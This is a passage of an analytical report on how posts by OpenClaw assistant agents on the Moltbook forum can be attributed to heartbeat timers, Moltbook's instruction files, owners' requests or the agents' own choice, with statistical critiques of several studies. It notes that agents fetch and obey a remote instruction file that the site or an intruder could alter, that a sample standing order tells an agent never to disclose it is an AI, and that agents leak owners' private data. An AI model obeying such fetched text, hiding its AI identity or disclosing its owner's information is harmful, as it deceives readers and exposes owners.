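# Who prompted the post? Attributing AI assistants' forum posts to standing instructions, owners' requests or the agents' own choice

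## How an assistant agent comes to post on a forum

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post and people may only read. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on January 28, 2026, and modeled it on Reddit. Agents post in topic sections called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. Two days after the opening, the front page listed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, according to *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026). By March 3 it listed 2,852,409 agents and 1,772,183 posts, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026). Meta bought the site a week later. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days and found that they came from 120,811 agents, far fewer than the site listed.

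Most of the members run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a way to reach a model through WhatsApp. He called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and gave it its present name at the end of January. OpenClaw runs all day on the user's own computer. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes a single process, the Gateway, that connects the user's messaging apps, a set of tools and a language model hosted elsewhere. The model, software, files and tools together make up an assistant agent. The agent acts for one person, its owner, who set it up and can write to it at any time.

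Within days of the launch, headlines credited these agents with founding a religion and plotting against people. Readers of the forum could not tell from the page whether an agent had come up with a post by itself, its owner had asked for it, or the owner had typed it. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what starts the model running and what input it has when it writes.

### From installation to post

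The owner usually starts the process. Owners could copy a one-line message from Moltbook's front page into a chat with their agent, requesting that it read the forum's skill file and follow its instructions. A skill file is a plain-text page that explains how and when an agent should use a service. Willison shows that the agent downloads this file and a few companions with ordinary shell commands, registers an account and sends its owner a link. The owner then claims the account by posting on X.

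OpenClaw has a recurring timer called the heartbeat. Each time it fires, the software runs the model and points it to a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, which the owner or the agent can edit. Moltbook's skill file also includes an instruction to add the forum to that checklist. In the January wording of the new entry, if four hours or more have passed since the last visit, the agent should fetch a second instruction file from Moltbook's website "and follow it", and note the time in its memory.

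Willison worried about security, since a great many machines would obey whatever the site's owner, or someone who had broken into the site, put in that second file. The file also complicates attribution. It is a standing instruction, because it is written in advance and the agent reads it on every run, but Moltbook writes it rather than the agent's owner. Moltbook can also change it without the agent's owner doing anything or knowing about it.

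When the timer fires, OpenClaw sends the model a fixed prompt where an owner's message would normally go. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a documentation page from three weeks before Moltbook opened, gives a loose version, with instructions to read the checklist if it exists, consider outstanding tasks, and check on "your human" now and then during the day. By July OpenClaw had a tighter default, which tells the model to follow the checklist strictly and not to revive old tasks from earlier chats. Owners can also substitute their own prompt, so an outsider can't be sure which wording a particular agent had in February.

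The model receives more than the checklist. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's short guide, lists files for personality and values, long-term memory, and rules of conduct. Wieczorek adds a file about the owner and the agent's logs for that day and the day before. By default, the heartbeat also runs in the same session as the owner's chats, so the model receives the conversation so far. If an owner complains about a landlord at noon, the complaint is still available as material for a post at three o'clock, even though the owner didn't ask for one.

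Then the agent fetches Moltbook's instruction file and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe it as checking the feed, possibly commenting or posting, and moving on. It posts by sending a web request that includes the account's key. If nothing needs doing, the agent returns a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw discards, and nobody sees anything. The owner may also see nothing when the agent does post, so an owner who claims to be surprised by a post may well be telling the truth. According to the July documentation, OpenClaw by default delivers the heartbeat's reply to no one, and the agent posts to the forum through a tool, not through that reply.

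OpenClaw skips the run if the checklist file exists but is empty. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and "the model decides what to do". This is about as close as the software comes to letting an agent choose freely, but a timer still starts the run, and the agent still receives a prompt and usually a good deal of memory.

ChatBotKit, a company that sells tools for building agents, has published the record of a very similar run by a demonstration agent that isn't an OpenClaw agent. A trigger, an event that starts a run of the model, sends the agent a message to fetch some instructions and carry them out. The agent loads its Moltbook instructions, opens its dashboard on the forum, reads the comments on two of its earlier posts, and then replies and upvotes. The instructions also include an open-ended item, "write new post / observations".

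In another run that ChatBotKit recorded, the same agent did write a post, a joke beginning "the algorithm knows I refreshed the feed 47 times today". Moltbook refused it because the owner had not finished setting up the account, and the agent saved the draft in a file for a later run. A run that publishes such a draft may have a different trigger from the run that wrote it.

### Thirty minutes or four hours

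Accounts of Moltbook differ on whether the agents visit every 30 minutes or every four hours. The two figures come from different settings, one in OpenClaw and one in Moltbook's files.

OpenClaw's timer sets how often the model runs. The default was 30 minutes in the documentation of early January and still is, except that some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models lengthen it to an hour. Moltbook's checklist entry sets the minimum time between visits to the forum, which was four hours in January. An agent with both defaults would therefore wake eight times in four hours. On seven of those occasions, the model would read the Moltbook entry, compare the time with the last recorded visit, and not visit the forum.

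Zerhoudi and colleagues established from archived copies of the files that Moltbook cut its own interval to 30 minutes on February 5. From then on it matched OpenClaw's timer. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gives the older figure of four hours, based on material gathered in the first two weeks. Schlicht had already mentioned an interval of about half an hour in January, but he may have been thinking of OpenClaw's timer.

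The change may not have reached every agent at once. An agent that had joined in January had a four-hour entry in a file on its owner's machine. Moltbook could not edit that file directly, so the entry would stay until the agent or its owner rewrote it. Neither interval is exact. OpenClaw postpones a heartbeat while the agent is busy, and owners can confine the timer to certain hours, change its pace or switch it off. The four-hour rule also depended on the model to record the time of each visit and work out how long ago it was. Weidener and colleagues mention an early study that looked for a four-hour rhythm in the posts and found no reliable one, which is roughly what one would expect with such irregular timing.

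### The wording of Moltbook's instructions

Moltbook's files encouraged participation in general terms. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote the statement that "communities need participation to thrive" and the advice to "be the friend who shows up". The heartbeat file turned this encouragement into an eight-step procedure. In about March 1, Moltbook replaced it with a four-step routine in which the first priority was to answer activity on the agent's own posts. The new file also included the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", presumably because somebody at Moltbook thought that agents had been doing so.

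Posts fell from 33,868 a day to 17,616 after the rewrite, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop directly to that line. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because Moltbook changed several things in the same rewrite and only four days of data follow it. The daily count had also jumped from about 12,000 to nearly 32,000 after a different change on February 25, so part of the fall may be that earlier surge fading.

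The same paper also concludes more generally that agents carry out the steps in the checklist and ignore advice given elsewhere. If so, a numbered step is much more likely to be the cause of a post than friendly encouragement. This is plausible, but upvoting, one of the main examples, offers little support for it. Upvoting was only advice until March and a step afterwards, yet the share of comments with any upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly.

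Even a sample command can influence what agents do. Every posting example in the archived files used the submolt called "general", and 63% of all posts were made there. The samples explain only part of this, since 64% of the posts in "general" are automated messages for minting cryptocurrency tokens. The other posts there make up about 23% of all posts on the forum.

### Other ways a post can start

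OpenClaw also runs scheduled jobs, long known as cron jobs and now as automations. OpenClaw's *Automation* recommends them for work that has its own instructions or needs an exact hour, such as a report at nine every morning. A daily Moltbook post would fit that description. The agent may have set up the job itself. In an example from Notes from Zero's *How OpenClaw Works*, an owner asks in chat for a daily reminder to take medication, and the agent writes the schedule entry. Weeks later, such a job can look like the agent's own habit, although an owner asked for it.

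According to ClawDocs' *Automation & Integrations*, an unofficial guide to the current version, a scheduled job can contain a prompt for the agent, a shell command or a script. A job that runs a command or script can therefore publish a post from the agent's machine, under the agent's name, without any model running.

More simply, the owner can send an owner nudge, a message, usually in chat, that requests or suggests a particular post. Fortune (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who expects the nudge "Go post something on Moltbook" to produce something very like a Reddit comment "with AI tropes associated with it", because models have learned from both Reddit and science fiction about AI. An owner who sends that message has caused the post without choosing its subject or wording, so even a reflection on machine consciousness may result from a five-word request.

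Weidener and colleagues point out that an incoming message on any connected channel can also trigger an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw provides webhooks too, which let an outside service start a run over the web. An email or an alert could therefore start a run that ends in a forum post. Replies on Moltbook do not necessarily trigger a run. ChatBotKit's agent found the comments on its posts only because a scheduled run had prompted it to look.

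Finally, there may be no agent involved. Moltbook accepts posts as web requests, so anyone with an account's key can send one by hand or with a short script. This is direct posting, and the forum displays the result like any other post. Owners normally have their agents' keys, and for a time in late January strangers could get them too, through an exposed database.

### Four questions about one post

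Something triggers every run of the model, and between runs it computes nothing. The term "self-initiated" is therefore useful only for describing what the agent did after a run started. A post is self-initiated if no standing instruction or owner nudge asked for it, or if none specified its subject, even if a timer started the run. If the term required the agent to start its own run, no post on Moltbook would qualify. If it required only that no person was at the keyboard, every post from a scheduled job would qualify, including a text the owner wrote last week.

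That definition mixes questions that are better kept separate. For any post, one can ask what woke the agent, what led it to post at all, what set the subject, and who chose the words. People who disagree about whether a post was "really" the agent's may agree on all four answers and differ only about which of them matters.

Take an invented example. One Tuesday evening an agent's account publishes this:

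> Tonight I deleted a note about my human that was true but unkind. I can't tell whether that was tact or forgetting.

The post could have begun when the heartbeat fired and a visit to Moltbook was due. The forum's checklist has a step for writing a post, so the model may have gone through the day's log, found that it had tidied its memory file an hour earlier, and written a post about that.

An owner who has been reading about AI and memory may also ask the model over Telegram to post something on Moltbook about deleting memories. The model does so, and there may or may not have been a note.

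In another version, the heartbeat triggers the weekly clean-up of the memory file instead. No forum visit is due, and neither the checklist nor the chat mentions posting. The agent deletes the note, then posts about the deletion on Moltbook.

Or the owner thinks up both sentences on the bus and sends them with the account's key.

| History | What woke the agent | What led to a post at all | What set the subject | Who chose the words |
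|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine forum visit | Heartbeat timer | Moltbook's standing instruction | The model, from its log | The model |
| Request in chat | Owner's message | The owner | The owner | The model |
| Memory clean-up | Heartbeat timer | The model | The model, from the task in hand | The model |
| Typed on the bus | Nothing; no run took place | The owner | The owner | The owner |

The public text is the same in every case. When people say that an agent posted by itself, they have in mind the memory clean-up, which differs from the routine visit in only one cell of the table. Under the definition above, the post from the routine visit is self-initiated in its subject but not in the decision to post, while the post from the clean-up is self-initiated in both. In the chat request, the owner supplied everything except the wording, which is all that anyone else can see. This is the reverse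 of what many readers imagine a prompted post to be.

### Where the causes run together

Real cases seldom fit neatly into the rows of that table, mainly because standing instructions vary widely in how specific they are. From least to most specific, an owner might tell the agent to take part in the community, to post every day, to post every day about memory, to make a list of given points, or to publish a finished text at eight. A scheduled job of the last kind is a standing instruction in form, but it has the same effect as direct posting. I don't think anyone could say exactly where in this range a standing instruction becomes direct posting.

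OpenClaw's *Standing orders*, a guide to writing such instructions, includes one for social media that falls near the middle of the range. The agent reviews audience figures on Monday and drafts posts from Tuesday to Thursday in the brand's voice, and it must never identify itself as an AI in public. For the first 30 days, the model chooses the words and much of the subject matter, but no post goes out until the owner reviews and approves it. The guide advises against starting an agent with authority as broad as "do whatever you think is best".

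Nudges can also become standing instructions. OpenClaw suggests that owners change the heartbeat checklist by asking the agent to rewrite it in an ordinary chat. An offhand "you should post more about philosophy" can end up as a line in a file that the model reads on every run for months. An experimental feature that OpenClaw removed in August 2026 extracted follow-ups from conversations and delivered them through the heartbeat, so a remark could become a task even if the owner never phrased it as a request. Personality files influence posts less directly, and experimenters have tried to measure that influence.

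Moltbook's own files raise the same difficulty for nearly every post on the site. An agent that has installed the skill always has a general invitation to post on file, including during the memory clean-up in the example. A strict reader could conclude that no such agent ever makes a wholly self-initiated post. A more lenient reader could reply that advice to "be the friend who shows up" doesn't explain why an agent posted one Tuesday and not the one before. Both readings of the decision to post are defensible, but the lenient reading is stronger for the choice of subject, since the invitation doesn't mention deleted notes.

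## What the text of a public post can show

The invented post about a deleted note reads the same in all four of its histories. Real posts offer more evidence because agents mention their owners and files, some respond within seconds, and there are more than a million posts to compare.

Of the four questions, the text is most useful for determining who chose the words. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) trained a classifier to tell Moltbook texts from Reddit texts on matched topics. Using vocabulary alone, it scored about 0.95 out of 1, and hiding giveaway words such as "moltbook" and "agent" hardly lowered the score. Language models evidently write most of the forum. But the training data labeled every Moltbook text as AI-written, including anything an owner had typed. Identifying a post as model-written also doesn't show whether an owner asked for it.

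### The argument that no single post can be attributed

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that public data can never show whether a person directed a particular post. They give each post a hidden variable, *z*, which is 0 if the agent generated the post autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. An outsider sees only the observables, *X*, which are the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies. They conjecture that *X* does not identify *z* for a single post if owners can give agents any private instructions beforehand.

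They argue for this by construction. For any autonomous post on topic T, in community C, at time t, an owner could have privately told an agent to write about T, in the style of C, at around t. The result could be the same post, and outsiders can't see the instruction, so *X* fits both values of *z*. An instruction this loose would rarely produce the same words, but an owner can also dictate the text. They recognize that direction ranges from "be helpful" to dictation, but they use two values because, if the extremes look alike, no finer classification can succeed.

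However, it can be unclear whether *z* should be 0 or 1, even to someone who has read every file on the owner's machine. In the routine forum visit described earlier, for example, Moltbook's checklist led to the post, but the model found the subject in its log. Part of the problem is that a term is undefined, which more evidence would not fix.

The conjecture also applies only to outsiders. The paper acknowledges that disclosing agents' prompts could partly solve the problem, and access to configuration files and session logs would help more.

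### Evidence can still shift the odds

The construction shows that a directed post could have the same public features as an autonomous one. Those features would be worthless as evidence only if both kinds of post had them equally often, which the construction does not show. The paper nevertheless concludes that more data and better classifiers cannot resolve the uncertainty. That is true if resolving it means reaching certainty, but the features may still make one origin more likely than the other, just as a fever helps doctors narrow a diagnosis even though dozens of illnesses can cause it.

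Suppose, with invented numbers, that owners asked for 400 of 1,000 posts, and that 30% of those posts advertise something the owner sells, compared with 5% of the rest. That makes 150 advertisements, 120 of which owners asked for. Learning that a post is an advertisement therefore raises the chance that an owner asked for it from 40% to 80%. Advertisements are six times as common among requested posts as among the rest, so seeing one multiplies the odds of a request by six, from 2:3 to 4:1.

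The result depends heavily on how common requests are to begin with (all numbers invented):

| Requested posts per 1,000 | Requested posts with an advertisement | Other posts with an advertisement | Chance that an advertisement was requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 40% |

Treating an advertisement as proof of a request would be wrong for 30 of 150 posts in the first case and for most of them in the second. Moltbook's public archive contains neither the starting share nor the two frequencies.

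The text of a post can't prove that an agent chose to write it, because an owner could always have dictated the text. A post can, in principle, contain strong evidence that an owner directed it, such as a quotation from the owner's request or a fact that only the owner could have supplied. The strength of weaker evidence depends on how much more often it would appear if an owner had asked for the post than if the owner hadn't.

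### Reactions faster than an owner could write

Zerhoudi and colleagues allow an exception for speed. If an agent posts about an event sooner than a person could write and send an instruction, the post is more likely to be autonomous. They call this partial, one-directional evidence, because a slow reaction does not show who prompted the post.

Speed rules out a nudge that the owner wrote in response to the event, but not a standing instruction. An owner who wrote "comment on every new model release as soon as it appears" last week will get a post within seconds, on a subject the owner chose. A script that watches a news feed may be faster still. An earlier nudge can also produce a fast post, since an agent told at noon to answer the newest posts may answer one that appeared at 12:01. The conjecture already covers instructions written in advance, so the exception is narrower than the paper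 suggests.

Reaction speed is also a poor test for ordinary OpenClaw agents. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes will usually see news many minutes late, and by then its owner could have read about it and typed a message. The accounts most likely to react in seconds are those that somebody set up to watch for events.

New posts on Moltbook are also events that agents can respond to. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, among posts that received comments, the median time to the first comment was 55 seconds, and a tenth received one within 6 seconds. They infer that an automated layer of commenters is always on. Some accounts may well have worked that way, but these times reflect only the quickest of thousands of visitors. If 15,000 agents, roughly the daily number in early February, each checked the site every half-hour, about eight would arrive every second, and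 one could easily start reading just as a post went up. Either way, few owners can have read those posts and then asked for the comments, though they may have asked their agents to comment in general.

### What agents give away about their owners

Zerhoudi and colleagues used simple text patterns to search 370,737 posts from the first twelve days and flagged 26.8% for disclosing private information, such as credentials, locations or the owner's identity. Here too, they take a disclosure as a sign that a human may have directed the agent but conclude nothing from the lack of one.

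A disclosure of the owner's information suggests only that the model had access to it when it wrote, as it does to the owner's recent chats by default. It may not be evidence that the owner requested the post. An owner who asked for a post, and perhaps checked it, would have some reason to keep passwords and addresses out, so leaked credentials could be more common in posts that nobody requested. Requested posts seem more likely to contain details the owner wants people to see, such as a product link or a launch date.

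*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how private details reach the forum without a request. The researchers matched 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared each pair on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they did randomly chosen users. This held even for agents with no public bio, and pairs that were alike in one respect tended to be alike in others. The researchers also used a language model to judge disclosure, and found that 34.6% of agents had revealed personal information about their owners, from occupations to health and finances. Disclosure was slightly more common among agents that more closely resembled their owners.

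Luo and colleagues think that agents' resemblance to their owners and the disclosures both come from what agents pick up in everyday use. This is plausible, but they assume that agents choose their topics independently and that people cannot write posts themselves. People could in fact post directly, and posts typed by an owner would naturally sound like the owner's tweets. Luo and colleagues did check that the link between resemblance and disclosure holds even if some accounts were run this way. The resemblance itself could still have other explanations, such as a detailed personality file, which an agent without a public bio may have and outsiders can't see.

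*When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that the owner determines through those files what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. That is too strong as a general rule, and the same paper accepts that some owners leave their agents a lot of latitude. An agent that writes constantly about its owner's field may be following a line in a file, drawing on a recent chat or carrying out a direct request, and the posts would look much the same in each case.

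Occasionally an agent mentions its owner's request. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophical study of the forum's first twelve days, quotes a January 29 post in which an agent called S1nth wrote that its owner had told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled on his phone. If this is true, the owner asked for a post and the model chose the topic. The model may have invented the request, since models do invent such details and a lazy owner suits the post's humor. Even so, the post is better evidence of an owner's prompting than a leaked password would be.

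### Subjects suggested by the skill file

Moltbook's skill file suggested three subjects for posts: something the agent had helped its human with that day, a tricky problem it wanted advice on, and AI or agent life. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) searched 226,938 posts for phrases matching these suggestions and found them in 5,585, or 2.46%. Agent life accounted for 1.37% of all posts, tricky problems for 0.76% and helping humans for 0.33%. Li concludes that the platform's explicit suggestions account for a modest fraction of the content.

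The search was too narrow to show that. Its search terms for agent life were phrases such as "agent life" and "being an AI". The invented post about the deleted note contains none of them, although agent life is its only subject. A broader search for "my human" and similar phrases matched 17.2% of content before the site's shutdown at the end of January, and Li attributes that wording to the skill file too. That attribution is also uncertain, because OpenClaw's heartbeat prompt already referred to "your human" before Moltbook opened.

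A match between a post and a suggested topic doesn't show that the suggestion caused the post. An owner who asks for "something about what you did for me today" will also get a post that matches. Even without a suggestion, a model writing for a forum of AI agents would probably write about AI life before long. Estimating the effect of the suggestions would require comparable posts from agents that had never read the suggestions.

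Readers also cannot identify posts on suggested subjects by stiff writing. When a language model rated posts for naturalness, those that matched a suggested subject averaged 4.71 out of 5 and the others averaged 3.53, no doubt partly because more than half of the others were promotional.

Li also scored posts for signs of owner involvement, such as advertising, reports of a completed task and exaggerated AI talk. These signs had no significant association with how regularly an account posted, which is Li's main sign of automation. Li takes this to mean that text and timing capture different kinds of human involvement. It could also mean that one of the two measures detects very little human involvement of any kind.

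### Three agents read closely

Lewis looks for signs of the agent instead of the owner. Lewis calls it "autoreflection" when a system recognizes the environment acting on it, describes its own machinery, reasons from that description to its own condition, and builds the results back into its operation. Agents were writing accurately about Moltbook and their own memory files within hours of the site's launch. The makers of the major models had released no new versions by then, so this knowledge of Moltbook cannot have come from training. Lewis concludes that it came from what the model read during the run.

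That much is convincing, but what the model read may include a message from the owner, and owners also know how the software works. Anyone who has set up OpenClaw is likely to know about SOUL.md, the personality file, and to have noticed that the agent forgets things between sessions. An accurate remark about these details is better evidence that the writer knows OpenClaw than that the writer is an agent rather than an owner. Lewis therefore picked three agents whose timing seemed to rule out a person at the keyboard.

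The busiest agent, eudaemon_0, published 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of its comments, each over 700 characters long, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. It warned that agents' personality files were unprotected, and recommended reading the forum through a disposable sub-agent with no access to passwords. Lewis notes that these subjects closely matched its work building a security tool for its owner. In its profile, which *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reproduces, it offers to help agents connect securely "through ClaudeConnect". An owner who wanted attention for such a tool could have asked for a campaign about trust between agents and received much the same posts.

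An owner's request is a weaker explanation for the ideas eudaemon_0 borrowed from other agents. AI-Noon, the assistant of a Muslim household in Singapore, had described *isnad*, the chain of narrators scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet, as an early form of error correction. Within hours eudaemon_0 was using AI-Noon's religious vocabulary. The next day it applied *isnad* to the problem that agents running on the same model cannot independently confirm one another. An owner is unlikely to have planned this, so it is good evidence that the model took material from the feed and worked out the details, though the owner may still have set the general subject.

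Ronin published 522 posts and comments, 34 of them within a second of the one before. It claimed to have founded a group for builders with the rule "No metaphysics", but also wrote that an agent loses part of itself whenever it summarizes its past. After hitting a limit on its use of a model, it wrote that its owner's bank account constrained its thinking. It also reported building a system to switch access keys, though the evidence for that system is Ronin's own account. Lewis reads this as an agent working out a remedy for its own limits. But the owner, who presumably paid for the model, could have hit the same limit and asked for a post about it. That post would contain the same facts and probably the same complaint.

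The third agent, void_watcher, left 34 posts and comments in the archive, 32 of them from a single stretch of about eight hours. One post introduced Moltspeak, an invented language with different words for "I" depending on whether it means the current session, one of several running copies, the model's weights, or a self reconstructed from a summary. Three agents commented, and about three minutes later void_watcher posted a different reply to each, all within 1.1 seconds. Lewis argues that no person could have written the replies before the comments existed or typed them that fast.

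Both points are right, but three minutes is long enough for an owner to see the comments and tell the agent to answer them. That would produce the same short wait and batch of replies. Lewis accepts that the timing cannot show that a machine wrote the long essays. An owner who spent the evening prompting a wordy model could also have produced eight hours of writing on grammar and cosmology.

Lewis's main thesis still holds despite these objections, since autoreflection as defined does not require that humans played no part. But the evidence doesn't support Lewis's description of the texts as "unprompted". Fast, well-informed replies make it very unlikely that a person typed them by hand, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody requested them. Lewis also suggests that the reflective tone comes from OpenClaw's template files, and by April the default personality file included the line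 "You're becoming someone." If so, much of what sounds most spontaneous on Moltbook comes from a standing instruction by the software's makers.

Close reading and timing can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same account. On launch day an agent posted about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li finds the post sophisticated enough to suggest "careful human composition". The author was apparently Dominus, which Lewis treats as automated because it published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one that same night. Both could be right if the owner wrote the post and the agent wrote the comments. But sophistication is a poor sign of a human author, because models can easily produce that kind of essay.

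### Comparing many posts at once

Researchers can estimate what share of posts owners requested even when they are unsure who prompted each one. In the invented example, advertisements appeared in 30% of requested posts and 5% of the others. Suppose they appeared in 15% of all posts. If *s* is the share that owners requested, then 0.15 = 0.30*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.4. To use this method, researchers first need to measure the two rates in posts of known origin.

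Zerhoudi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over many independent cases is likely to fall from the true value. For a share measured across 18,750 agents, the chance of being off by a percentage point or more is below 5%. They ranked agents by a score combining karma, verified email, followers, a confirmed link to an owner, and the ratio of comments to posts, then compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The top group was active in more communities, wrote in a more varied style and had fewer one-off participants. These differences are large, but nothing in the data connects a verified email address with how often an owner makes requests. The researchers claim only that the signals sort agents into tiers of quality.

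Changes in Moltbook's files allow more direct comparisons. On February 14 the skill file gained a line forbidding cryptocurrency promotion in the submolt "general". Zerhoudi and colleagues report in *Form Without Function* that cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. But other posts fell too, and the cryptocurrency share dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so most of the decline probably had another cause. Even if the new line stopped some agents, the totals can't show which ones.

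Large numbers of posts also mislead when the posts are not independent. In the twelve-day archive, 32.9% of posts were duplicates with the same title and text. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied claims that posts from April and May made on behalf of AI agents as a group, for instance about their rights. Such claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal events and 3.0% of posts about no event, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in analyses that accounted for authorship. Only 26 of the 227 authors had written all 78 of the claims, and one author had written 46% of those about legal events. Cha and Kim point out that a few busy accounts whose prompts favor such talk would produce the same data. In that case, a single owner's personality file could account for nearly half of the apparent reaction to legal news.

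## What posting times can show

Moltbook's public data include the time of every post, often to a fraction of a second. Li uses those times to sort accounts by how far people steer them. OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes an agent at fixed intervals, so Li expects an agent left alone to post in a steady rhythm. Owners send messages at irregular times, which should disrupt that rhythm. If so, the regularity of an account's posts indicates whether a person has been prompting it.

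### Measuring regularity

Li puts an account's posts in order, takes the gaps between them, and computes the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Dividing by the mean lets us compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily. Here are two invented accounts, each with five posts in sixteen hours.

| Account | Post times | Gaps (hours) | Mean gap | Standard deviation | CoV |
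|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 08:00, 12:00, 16:00, 21:00, 00:00 | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| B | 19:00, 20:00, 21:00, 22:00, 11:00 | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 5.20 | 1.30 |

For account B, the gaps differ from the mean of 4 hours by −3, −3, −3 and 9 hours. The squares of those differences average 27, and the square root of 27 is about 5.2. Dividing that by the mean gives 1.3.

Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and draws no conclusion from values in between. Account A would count as autonomous and account B as human-influenced. Account B's posting times do look like those of somebody who spent an evening with an agent and came back to it the next morning.

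The calculation excludes comments, because agents often write them in reaction to others, and ignores gaps of under a second, which probably come from duplicate posts. It also requires at least five posts per account, which ruled out 82% of the 55,932 accounts that Li collected up to February 10. It classified 15.3% of the remaining 9,838 as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

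Li took the cut-offs from a general convention about what counts as large variation, not from accounts whose owners' behavior was known, and acknowledges that no such accounts were available. Moving the cut-offs by 0.1 in either direction left the main patterns in place, but that shows only that the results don't depend on the exact numbers.

### Five posts are very few

Five posts give only four gaps, too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. Over a long history, an account that posted at completely random moments, with no timer, would have a CoV of about 1, at the edge of Li's human-influenced group. With only five posts, however, between 13% and 20% of such accounts would score below 0.5 by chance, depending on which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation is used. (This calculation is this report's, not Li's.) An unknown part of Li's 15.3% may therefore be due to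 chance.

Li's earlier analysis included accounts with as few as three posts, which have only two gaps. With so few gaps, 35% to 50% of accounts posting at random would fall below 0.5 by chance. The analysis classified 7,807 accounts, 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. When Li raised the minimum to five posts and extended the period from ten days to fourteen, the autonomous share fell by more than ten points and the human-influenced share rose by eighteen. These shifts could have occurred without any change in owners' behavior.

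Li noticed part of the effect. Extending the period cut the autonomous share by 4.7 points, because accounts that had looked regular over a few days turned out not to be. When Li instead recalculated the CoV over three-day windows, 39.3% of the accounts active from February 7 to 10 looked autonomous, more than twice the figure for the whole fortnight.

### What changed between the two versions

The abstract of Li's first version, submitted on February 7, states that the timing signal "converges with independent content, ownership, and network indicators". That agreement would have been valuable support. If irregular accounts also wrote more like prompted accounts and belonged to more suspicious owners, timing would probably reflect a real difference between the accounts.

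Even then, the agreement was weak. Owners with no Twitter followers, whom Li suspected of using throwaway accounts, made up 18.3% of owners in the most regular group and 28.5% in the most irregular. A 0-to-1 score for signs of owner involvement in the text rose from 0.057 to 0.118 across the same groups. Regularity accounted for about 3% of the variation in that score.

In the revision, dated five days later, timing no longer agreed with text or ownership. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.04 for both pairs. The text score had become cruder because Li had first used a language model's ratings but had only keyword matching for the larger collection. That might explain why timing lost its association with text, but not why it lost its association with ownership, since that comparison didn't involve the wording of posts.

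In the first version, Li counted agreement between the signals as confirmation, but in the revision, Li interprets their lack of agreement as a sign that they capture different kinds of human involvement. It is hard to see what result would have counted against the method. The main evidence in the revision is the order in which accounts returned after Moltbook's shutdown in early February. Li also warns in a note that the work went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain.

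### Four accounts that flooded the comments

Posting times are much better at revealing scripts. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in Li's first collection, or 32.4%. Of their comments whose times Li could read, 99.8% were posted on one day, February 5. That is 118,199 comments, or one every 0.7 seconds across the four accounts, which is faster than anyone could type them.

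At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, and the median time between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that a single person controlled all four. Separate scripts watching the same list of new posts would also tend to comment close together, although 12 seconds is a small gap for accounts that took an average of 12 minutes to comment on a post. The wording of the comments varied more than that of ordinary accounts, which is evidence against common control, but one person could get that variety by using many different prompts. The four accounts were therefore probably under common control and almost certainly automated.

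The figure of a third applies only to the comments Li collected. Moltbook's own counter recorded 11.8 million comments in the first twelve days, according to *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how varied the agents' writing is. That is far more than any researcher downloaded, so the four accounts' share of the total could be quite different.

The evidence against these four accounts is their speed, their volume and their arrival at the same posts, not their CoV. Li's calculation leaves out comments, partly because these accounts would have distorted it. If it had included comments, the accounts would probably have scored as human-influenced. They left a few comments on scattered days before the flood, and the mix of gaps of a day or more with gaps of a second would have produced a high CoV.

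After the four stopped, others took their place. FiverrClawOfficial left 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart, which Li attributes to a person running a script slowed by a rate limit. That is surely right, but it seems inconsistent with Li's treatment of posts, where a steady rhythm is taken as a sign that an agent is acting without a person's direction.

### What happens if the agent can choose not to post

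The heartbeat makes an agent wake regularly, but whether it posts regularly depends on how often it decides to post once awake. A short derivation, made for this report and not taken from Li, shows how much this matters.

Suppose a timer wakes the agent every *T* hours. Each time, the agent posts with probability *p*, whatever it did on earlier occasions. The gap between two posts is then one interval with probability *p*, two intervals with probability *p*(1 − *p*), three with probability *p*(1 − *p*)², and so on. This is the geometric distribution, which has a mean of 1/*p* and a variance of (1 − *p*)/*p*². In hours,

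mean gap = *T*/*p*

standard deviation = *T*√(1 − *p*)/*p*

CoV = √(1 − *p*)

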